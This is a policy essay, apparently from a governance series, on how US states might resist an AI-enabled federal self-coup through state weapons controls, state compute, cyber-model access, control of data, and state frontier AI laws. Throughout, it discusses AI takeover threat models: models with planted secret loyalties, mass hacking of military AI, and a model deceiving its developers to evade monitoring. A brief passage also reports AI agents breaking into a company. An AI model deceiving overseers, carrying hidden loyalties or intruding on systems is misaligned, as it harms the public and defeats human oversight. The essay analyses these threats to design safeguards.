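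Software may be the hardest part. A well-designed machine accepts only updates that carry a valid digital signature, a code that shows who approved them. Whoever holds the secret key that makes the signature can change what the machine does, including whose orders it obeys. If only the manufacturer has a key, a president could redirect every state's fleet by pressuring one company. A state could require two signatures, the manufacturer's and its own, and test each update on a few machines before signing it. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of the approved AI model and regularly check the copy in use against it for changes, as Forethought recommends for AI developers. But if approval takes weeks, known security holes stay open in the meantime.

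Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. This is a sensible protection against weapons attacking their owners, but whoever holds the switch can disarm the state. In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved them to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. A state would therefore want to hold its own switch and give its courts control of a second, with a different code for each state.

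### Whether a state force would help

No state could win a war against the federal military, any more than Prussia's police or Brazil's could have beaten a united national army. A state's machines might still stop a small group of federal agents from quietly seizing ballot boxes or arresting a governor. The president would then have to order an open attack, and soldiers, judges and members of Congress would have to decide whether to go along with it. But the state might delay a fully automated army loyal to one person by only a few hours.

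A cyberattack could remove even that protection. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools breaks into many military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Separate state fleets would make this harder if they ran different software, but if all fifty states bought the same cheap system, one attack could work against all of them. States with small security teams would also be easier to attack. Forethought recommends using powerful AI hacking tools to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before those tools become widely available. State police networks would need the same help, preferably from someone other than the president.

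If the machines do work, two armed levels of government might fight. In January 2024, Texas Guard troops under Governor Abbott took over a riverside park in the border town of Eagle Pass and kept federal Border Patrol agents out. Texas said it was defending itself against an invasion, while the Biden administration said the state was obstructing federal law. Nobody fired, and Biden did not federalise the Guard. CNAS's *Stress-Testing State Power* (2024) describes an exercise later that year in which former officials and Guard leaders simulated another dispute over the Texas Guard, this time during a protest. Huq and Clopton warn that reprisals between Washington and the states may already be provoking further reprisals. Armed machines would make such a stand-off more dangerous, because they can react to a false alarm before anyone has called the other side.

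Forethought tentatively suggests banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with a human insurrection. If the ban held at both levels of government, a state would have much less need for armed machines. The ban would be hard to enforce, since a software update could remove the restriction and outsiders might not notice until the machines were on the street.

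States could instead share control of the national machines. Federal armed robots might operate inside a state only if the governor agreed or a court approved, and the machines would check for a code from one or the other. This goes beyond what Forethought proposes, but it would extend Forethought's idea of multiple approvals to another level of government. Eisenhower could still have acted at Little Rock, because he was enforcing court orders. In Los Angeles, California had to sue to get its troops back after the president had sent them. Under this rule, he would have had to win in court before sending machines, so delay would have favoured the state.

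Kavanaugh's courthouse is the difficult case, because the judges who would have to approve the use of the machines might be inside it. A short emergency exception would solve that problem, but a president planning a self-coup would probably begin by declaring an emergency. Even a short exception might be long enough for the attempt, since Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law lasted only about six hours. The exception could allow only a few machines, without lethal weapons, to guard federal buildings, but they might be too few to stop a large mob.

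## Who holds the models, computers and data

Even a state without armed drones may use AI to pay benefits, answer tax questions and dispatch ambulances. To keep using it during a dispute with the national government, the state needs a capable model, computers to run it on, staff who can keep both working, and data that the national government can't withhold.

Running services requires the least capable models. Software that reads benefit claims has to work every day, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. Access to data can be a bigger problem, because a benefits office may check a claimant's identity against federal Social Security records. Without access to those records, a state that owned its model and computers could still be unable to process a claim.

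Defending networks is harder because how capable a state's model must be depends on the models attackers have. If attackers have a model that finds software flaws in an afternoon, a state with a much weaker one may find the same flaws too late.

A state that wants to check the national government's AI usually can't inspect the system, but it can compare the system's results with its own records. In late 2025, for example, Texas ran its voter roll through a federal citizenship database, which flagged 2,724 voters as possible non-citizens. Officials in Travis County found that some of them had already proved their citizenship at a state licence office. A state could check an AI system's list of suspects in the same way if it still had its own records.

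### State computers beside private ones

New York has built more than most states. Empire AI, a consortium of ten universities and research institutes, has a new $40 million supercomputer called Beta, which Governor Hochul's office announced in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Beta has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Empire AI. The consortium's first machine, Alpha, came online in October 2024 with 192 older chips, based on specifications from RPI, a member university. A permanent facility called Gamma should be ready by the end of 2027. The whole project has more than $500 million in funding, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to CNYBJ, a business newspaper in central New York.

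Empire AI's computers are for researchers, not for running the state government. Several of its members are private universities, and more than 300 projects were waiting to use its Beta computer when it opened. In an emergency, the governor might persuade the consortium to lend part of the machine, but police and benefits records would still need security that a shared research computer may not have.

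California's plan for CalCompute is more ambitious. The 2025 law behind it calls for a cloud platform that the project fully owns and hosts, with staff to run it and train its users, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The California Legislature also required a report by 1 January 2027 on what CalCompute would cost and who might pay. The project can't start until the legislature funds it. In May 2026 the coalition said the legislature had not yet done so, which meant CalCompute still had no computers.

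Federal help for state computing is modest. In 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs. NSF pays for coordination, training and courses, but each consortium must pay for its own computing, according to CU Boulder's guide for applicants. A later administration could therefore cancel the grants without shutting down any computers, though the consortium might lose people who know how to use them.

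Private facilities are far larger than Beta, whose chips probably draw about half a megawatt. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is next at about 946 megawatts.

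Epoch AI also projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison. If one Blackwell chip is as powerful as two and a half H100s, Beta is equivalent to about 720 H100s, and Colossus 2 would be nearly 2,000 times as powerful. States are unlikely to catch up. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the most powerful single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

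### Why a state can run a model it could never train

A state can't train the strongest models because training them takes an enormous amount of computing in a short time. Epoch AI thinks the largest training run could soon use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s if current trends continue. A run that took three months on those chips would take almost 870 years on Beta. The state would also need to hire researchers who earn more at AI companies than any governor does.

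Running a finished model is much easier. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A Blackwell chip has a little under 200 gigabytes, so eight can hold the model with room left for users' text. Beta could run 36 copies at once, each serving many people at the same time. An eight-chip server costs roughly half a million dollars, which a state or a large city can afford.

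The state still has to get hold of a model, and most of the strongest ones are closed, meaning their developers don't release the parameters. But the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US government estimates a slightly longer gap. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

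Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the strongest closed models in cyber attack and defence range from about four to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. A state with the best open-weight model could therefore lag a company's own executives by more than the published estimates.

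A six-month lag hardly matters for reading benefit claims. It could matter a great deal for network defence, although attackers who can't get the closed models face the same lag. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. A state that takes a month to install updates would be vulnerable to anyone who can download that model.

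Defenders can download open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Most state agencies probably can't change tactics that quickly either.

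### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Forethought proposes letting defenders use AI hacking tools first, with AI companies and the armed forces among the earliest recipients. It also wants several parties to monitor the recipients, since someone with access could secretly exploit the flaws the tools find instead of patching them.

Two leading companies did something like this in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. The company gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. About 150 more joined in June, according to CloudEagle's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). The founding partners were mostly technology companies, such as Apple and Amazon Web Services, and none was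 a state or local government. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, relied on Anthropic's statements and public reporting. This suggests the centre had not used Mythos itself, even though Anthropic is a Californian company.

Access to Mythos was uneven within the federal government. The National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, was using it in April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA, the civilian agency that helps states and utilities defend their networks, didn't have it. In June, Defense One (2026) reported concerns that civilian agencies still lacked clear direction or consistent access, so the president evidently didn't have the model running across the whole government.

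Anthropic gave states weaker support. The company briefed more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials in May and planned a cyber defence programme for them based on its generally available models, according to Jenkins (2026). StateScoop reports that the $15 million programme is separate from Glasswing and that California and Texas joined early.

OpenAI has offered states more. In April it was working to get them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It later announced that it was opening a federal purchasing agreement to state, local and tribal governments and would approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, the middle level of its cyber programme. The table sets out what each company offers.

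| Access | What the user gets | State and local governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | General models with the usual refusals | Available to all |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from some general models, for verified defensive work | Approval promised to every verified government body |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, plus some specialist cyber models | May apply, at commercial prices |
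| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's newest specialist cyber model | Need Daybreak Red and a separate approval |
| Anthropic, state and local programme | Generally available Claude models, with training | Open to them |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos Preview | None among the founding partners |

A small town can now get useful defensive AI, though not automatically the strongest. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest general models.

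How much of this towns use may depend on money. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help defenders with few resources, including state and local governments. The commitment is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company expects recipients to use it within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. By then, a county may have built its routines around those products. The federal agreement waives the usual fee of $15 per user per month, so a state with 100,000 users would owe $18 million a year if the agreement ended. A large state could pay that, but a poor county might struggle to pay its share.

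Forethought suggests giving dangerous capabilities to recipients such as auditors, government AI institutes and representatives of different branches of government. It doesn't list states, but its reasoning could extend to them, because state police networks and vote-counting systems would be critical during a takeover. Giving the strongest cyber model to every county would make theft or misuse much more likely. It might be better for a few state-run centres to hold the model and search for security flaws on everyone else's behalf.

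Tennessee already has the beginnings of such a centre. According to testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the state isn't legally required to defend the networks of its towns and school districts, but it has worked with more than 1,500 organisations because an intruder in one network can reach others. Nearly 300 of them have joined a national information-sharing centre that gives them access to federal cybersecurity services. That is sensible in ordinary times, but the state might lose those services during a conflict with the president.

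### Why fifty customers are not fifty checks

If all fifty states run their courts, police dispatch and benefits on one company's model, they could all fail together in three ways.

If a model had a secret loyalty, every copy would have it, because the company trains the model once and serves the same parameters to all its customers. Fifty separate purchases would therefore be no more likely than one to include a copy without it.

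The company could also cut off a state that uses its model over the internet, because each request goes to servers run by the company or a cloud provider. Cancelling the state's account would stop its service immediately, and a technical failure at the company would stop service for every customer at once.

Finally, a president could pressure the company that supplies a state's AI. The federal government can't dismiss a state's officials, but it can threaten a supplier's contracts, licences or access to foreign markets. The company might then withdraw from a state that opposes the president, or quietly weaken the service there. If the company said this was a business decision, the governor would have nobody in the federal government to sue.

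### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic gives some evidence about the last danger. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out.

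On 3 March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a related case that month, a federal judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic. On 8 April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation, which kept the company out of defence contracts, according to an article on longform.social.

The pressure didn't isolate Anthropic, at least in those first months. The White House budget office was preparing to give civilian agencies access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was using it even though it is part of the Defense Department. Having a product the government badly wanted probably helped the company. A smaller supplier with mostly government customers might have given in, and other companies may have learned to avoid such a fight.

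In a later episode that is more worrying for states, the federal government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models, including that of its own foreign employees. The government had a plausible security reason. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned that people could get around the models' safeguards, and officials were reportedly concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to a newer model, Mythos 5. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to a press report on the website of Guthrie County, Iowa. Because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who had a say in which partners counted as trusted, a president in conflict with a governor could try to keep that state off the list.

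An opinion piece on the UC CalCompute Coalition's website argues that the federal government's break with Anthropic proved why California needs its own computers. They would help only partly, because even with enough chips the state could still be unable to run Claude, whose parameters Anthropic doesn't release.

### Several suppliers, local models and audits

States could buy from several suppliers, run models on their own machines, or pay for independent audits, but each of these would deal with only some of the dangers.

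| | A secret loyalty | A remote shutdown | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Affects some systems, and models from other developers may notice it | Other services continue, if staff can switch | The president has to press several companies |
| A model on the state's own machines | Remains in the downloaded copy | Has no effect on that copy | Affects updates and support, but not the copy already running |
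| Independent audits | May find it | No help | May expose changes that the company made |

Buying AI from several suppliers helps only if their models come from different developers and run in different companies' data centres. A state would also have to practise switching between them. If a benefits office has used one system for five years, its staff may be unable to move to another in the middle of a crisis.

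Running a model locally is the best protection against a shutdown, but several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and an American state may reasonably hesitate to use one in policing. Texas, New York and other states have banned the Chinese app DeepSeek from government devices. A downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to its developer, so it poses less of a privacy risk than an app, but any hidden disposition in the model would come with it. A state could choose a weaker open-weight model from outside China, which might be adequate for paying benefits.

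Forethought would let auditors see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also the training code and the records of how that code changed. Auditors who download an open-weight model get its parameters, but usually not its training data. A closed model's developer could provide everything, though states may need to bargain for it together, and a city has little chance of getting it alone.

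Auditing is one area where fifty governments could do better than one, because only one of them has to find the problem. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of detecting a secret loyalty. If ten states carry out independent audits with different methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If all ten hire the same firm to run the same tests, the chance stays near 30%. The states would also have to publish their findings and have a way to deal with false alarms, which become more frequent as the number of audits grows.

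A cheap and probably sensible arrangement for most states is to use commercial models for ordinary work and keep an open-weight model on state-owned servers as a backup for essential services. The backup would be slower and less capable, but switching to it for one day every few months would show staff which services fail without the supplier. The state would still depend on the very few companies that supply chips and replacement parts for its servers.

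### Voter rolls and benefit records

Lower levels of government already hold a great deal of data about their residents, which gives them an advantage. Traditionally, no federal office has had a complete list of the country's voters. An AI system that could search such a list alongside tax, benefit and location records would make it much easier to find political opponents or challenge thousands of voters at once.

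In 2025 the Justice Department began asking states for their complete voter rolls, including driving licence numbers and parts of Social Security numbers. The department said it needed the rolls to check whether states were removing ineligible voters, as federal law requires. Some states, including Texas, complied. Others refused, citing privacy and their constitutional authority over elections, and the department sued many of them. Shoran and Hardy report that in February 2026 President Trump called for nationalising elections and said that "states are just an agent of the federal government". The White House says it upholds federalism.

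The early rulings mostly favoured the states. In January and February 2026, federal judges in California, Oregon and Michigan dismissed the department's lawsuits against those states. Trump had appointed the Michigan judge. The department appealed, so these decisions did not settle the question.

In 2025 the Agriculture Department made a similar demand for the personal records of food aid recipients, saying it was looking for fraud and waste. It threatened to withhold money from states that refused. More than half the states complied, while a group of mostly Democratic-led states sued. In October a federal judge in San Francisco stopped the department from cutting off those states' funds while the case continued. The threat was serious because federal money made up 36% of state revenue in 2023, according to Shoran and Hardy.

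States had less control over records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because they had already sent the records to the federal government, which pays much of the programme's cost. In June 2025 the federal health department shared some of these records with immigration officials. The administration said this would help ensure that only eligible people received benefits. Several states sued, and a judge blocked the use of their records for immigration enforcement, but in December he ruled that officials could share basic details such as addresses.

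The food-aid and Medicaid cases differ mainly in who held the records when the dispute began. A state that has kept the only complete copy can refuse to hand it over and make the federal government go to court. Once the state has sent a copy, it has to persuade a judge to limit how federal officials use the data, and it may never learn whether they obeyed.

A state that refuses to hand over its rolls protects only its own residents. If thirty states hand theirs over, the federal government has a list covering those thirty, even if the other twenty refuse. But a partial list is less useful for some purposes, such as finding people who move between states. The federal government could also fill some gaps with data from commercial brokers. That would weaken the protection, though a state could still use its own records to expose errors in the brokers' data.

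States could answer federal agencies' questions without handing over their databases. An investigator with a lawful reason could ask about one person, and the state could check the request, reply and keep a record. Ordinary fraud investigations could continue. If an agency asked about 50,000 registered members of one party, state officials would have a chance to notice before releasing the records.

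## State laws on AI and federal pressure to remove them

States can guard their own records and also demand information from the companies that build AI. If a company's chief executive were building a secret loyalty into a new model, or a president were pressing a company for robots that ignore the law, people inside the company would probably know first. A state law can require the company to report its most dangerous work to a state office and protect employees who report what the company leaves out. The president can't dismiss the officials who read these reports, and a state attorney general can sue without the Justice Department's permission.

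Three states have laws on frontier AI. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first to require independent safety audits.

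The laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they have found in their internal use of their models. The other two laws have much the same requirements.

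| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companies must disclose their owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

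### What the laws would reveal about a takeover

The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk suit accidents and terrorism better than coups. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A coup attempt can fall short of the casualty threshold, as Yoon Suk Yeol's six hours of martial law in South Korea did when it killed nobody. Robots that carried out a president's illegal orders would be under human control, so they wouldn't meet the definition however many people they hurt.

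The laws offer slightly more protection in Forethought's other scenario, in which a chief executive uses AI systems to plant a secret loyalty. A developer's plan must explain how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders, but a chief executive could authorise the change. Developers have to report tampering with a model only if somebody is killed or injured. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if this materially raises a catastrophic risk, so a company might have to report a secretly loyal model that lied to its safety team.

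The most useful provision may be the one that lets a state attorney general penalise a large developer for breaking its own plan. If a company promises to test each model for hidden loyalties and then skips the tests, it breaks the law. The fine would be small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation, but a lawsuit could force the company to hand over documents. However, the company doesn't have to make that promise, and can later drop it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

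Whistleblowers could reveal more than the company's own reports. In California and Illinois, employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report concerns to the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer on another team who discovered a secret loyalty would have to rely on general whistleblower law. These protections will also help less if AI takes over most of the research, as Forethought expects.

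Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company. They will check whether the company has done what the law and its own plan require, so they could expose skipped tests but might not find an AI model's hidden loyalty if the tests had missed it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held AI developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it and to update the list when ownership changes. These disclosures might reveal that a president's ally had quietly bought into a developer. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%, which very few shareholders reach.

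Even a 72-hour deadline is too slow for a coup that succeeds or fails overnight, though it would be fast enough for a secret loyalty that takes years to spread. Confidentiality is a bigger problem. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. They have good reason to, since the reports may describe security flaws, but this can keep a warning from reaching anyone outside the office that received it. New York's officials may pass reports to other governments, while California's list of recipients doesn't mention other states.

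California and Illinois may also stop receiving companies' reports. Both states' laws let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead, and that scheme doesn't have to include reports to the state. If Congress created one, a company might report only to an agency whose head the president appoints. New York avoids this by requiring companies to send it a copy at the same time as they report to the federal government.

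According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states based their laws on the same template. This makes compliance cheaper, but the laws therefore share most of their gaps. California and Illinois also bar their cities from making their own rules for these developers, much as the federal government wants to bar the states from doing.

### The federal government's own use of AI

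All three laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" but not from unlawful activity, so they might still cover a self-coup. But a company would have to decide during a crisis that the president was breaking the law. A German court took three months to decide a similar question in 1932.

California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A military contract that barred a developer from discussing its work with outsiders might override the duty to report. New York and Illinois define a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, so a federal agency that trained its own model would not have to report to them.

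States can't close most of these gaps, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and the courts have long held that a state can't regulate federal operations directly. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland couldn't require the driver of a federal mail truck to get a state driving licence. A state that tried to ban a federal agency from using a particular surveillance system would almost certainly lose in court.

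Federal contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government itself, as long as a state treats them like everyone else. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law on compensation for sick workers at a nuclear site because it applied only to people working for the federal government. A state could probably require every large developer to publish its safety tests, including those that supply the army, but it couldn't impose a rule on army suppliers alone.

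A state has far more control over what it contributes to federal AI. It can decide whether its police search for people on a federal agency's behalf, whether its cameras feed a federal system and, within limits, whether it hands over its records.

### Preemption, commandeering and federal money

The anti-commandeering rule protects that freedom to withhold help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't conscript state officers to run a federal programme. The law at issue required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the same rule to state legislatures. Congress had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, which the Court treated as an order to legislators about which laws they could pass.

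The rule gives much less protection to a state's AI laws. Congress can preempt state law by regulating private parties, so it could give AI developers a single set of federal duties and free them from any others. Such a law would preempt SB 53, although California could still refuse to lend its police to federal agents.

The president can't preempt state law alone. A federal agency can do so through regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

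Federal grants offer a way around both limits. Congress may attach conditions to them if the conditions are clear and related to the grant's purpose, and if states have a real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget at risk. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that it was coercive to threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money, more than 10% of a typical state's budget. It is uncertain whether the Court would allow a threat between these two sizes. It is also doubtful whether a president can add a condition that Congress never approved.

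### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI regulation that he regarded as fragmented and burdensome. He directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge such laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" could also lose the broadband money left over after paying for new networks. The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

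The White House followed on 20 March with a proposal for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposal left states their traditional powers over fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and it dropped the explicit threat to funding. But Ko and Stroud (2026) point out in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* that the proposal didn't withdraw the December order. They call the result "managed federalism", in which states formally keep their authority but the executive branch discourages them from using it.

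In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over its law against discrimination by AI systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department objected to the law's exemption for systems that increase diversity, because it allowed companies to treat people differently by race or sex. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said states shouldn't force models to alter truthful answers, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

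Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A ruling became unnecessary on 14 May, when the governor, Jared Polis, signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new law had lost many important safety and testing requirements. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may only have hastened the change.

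Ko and Stroud think the threat of federal action has stopped other bills from becoming law. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed safety and transparency duties for AI developers. His bill passed its committee unanimously but failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In Arizona, interest in a bill on labelling misleading AI-generated media faded after the December order. Bills fail for many reasons, and the Arizona evidence is thin because it comes from Ko and Stroud's own part in early discussions.

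New York, Illinois and Connecticut went ahead anyway, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections. All three states have Democratic governors, while Republicans control the legislatures of Utah and Arizona. The sample is very small, but it fits the pattern of presidents having more influence over states run by their own party.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on another theory. Its draft statement said that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed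 a statute.

In September xAI failed to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. But that case was about free speech, and the judge relied partly on the company's delay in suing, so it offers little evidence of how courts would rule on preemption.

Congress has come closer to acting. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Those are most of the provisions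 that could help reveal a takeover. States would keep their general laws and control over their own purchases.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

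General laws may be harder to displace than AI laws. On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). An attorney general might similarly argue that a company selling a secretly loyal model had deceived its customers, but only after someone had discovered the loyalty.

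### Grants and prosecutions as pressure

The broadband threat is part of a wider conflict that Huq and Clopton call "agonistic federalism". In this kind of conflict, each side wants to win the policy dispute and also take away the other's power to decide, and it pushes its formal powers past the usual limits. They see precedents in the decades before the Civil War and argue that the second Trump administration has revived this style with three methods. Huq and Clopton have both advised state and local governments, so they aren't neutral observers.

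One method is to use a shared programme against a state in an unrelated dispute. In 2025 the Agriculture Department stopped some of the money that helps Maine feed children because the state allowed transgender girls to compete in girls' sports, which the administration said broke the federal law against sex discrimination. President Trump also wanted an apology from the governor. A federal judge ordered the department to release the money.

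The federal government can also withdraw services that states can't easily replace. Huq and Clopton give the example of weather forecasting, where staff cuts left some offices unable to provide 24-hour coverage when tornadoes struck Kentucky in May 2025. The cuts were national and affected Republican states too, so they are better evidence of how much states depend on the federal government than of an attempt to punish particular states.

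Federal prosecution of state officials is the most direct threat to state AI laws, because the attorney general enforces them in all three states. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged New York's attorney general, Letitia James, with bank fraud, which she denied. She had earlier won a civil fraud case against Trump, and Huq and Clopton write that he seems to have urged the indictment. The Justice Department said that no one was above the law. A judge dismissed the charges that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Even a failed prosecution takes up an official's time and money, and the next attorney general may hesitate to sue a company that the president favours.

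### One national rule or many

There are good arguments for national rules. AI companies sell the same model everywhere. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. He says small firms suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preempting state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

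The federal government has intelligence agencies and a centre for testing AI models, which no state can match. If companies follow California's rules everywhere because they are the strictest, its legislature in effect makes policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California.

Even many defenders of state power would leave the largest AI risks to the federal government. On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas such as consumer protection, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia takes a similar view. This division of labour is sensible in normal times. But during a takeover, other governments would need information about the most dangerous models, and under this division only the national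 executive might receive it.

A national AI law could set minimum protections and let states add to them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle any direct conflicts. Ko and Stroud compare this approach with employment law, where Congress has set minimum protections against discrimination and states can add their own. If a federal agency decides whether a state law is stronger than the federal minimum, the president could influence which state laws stay in force.

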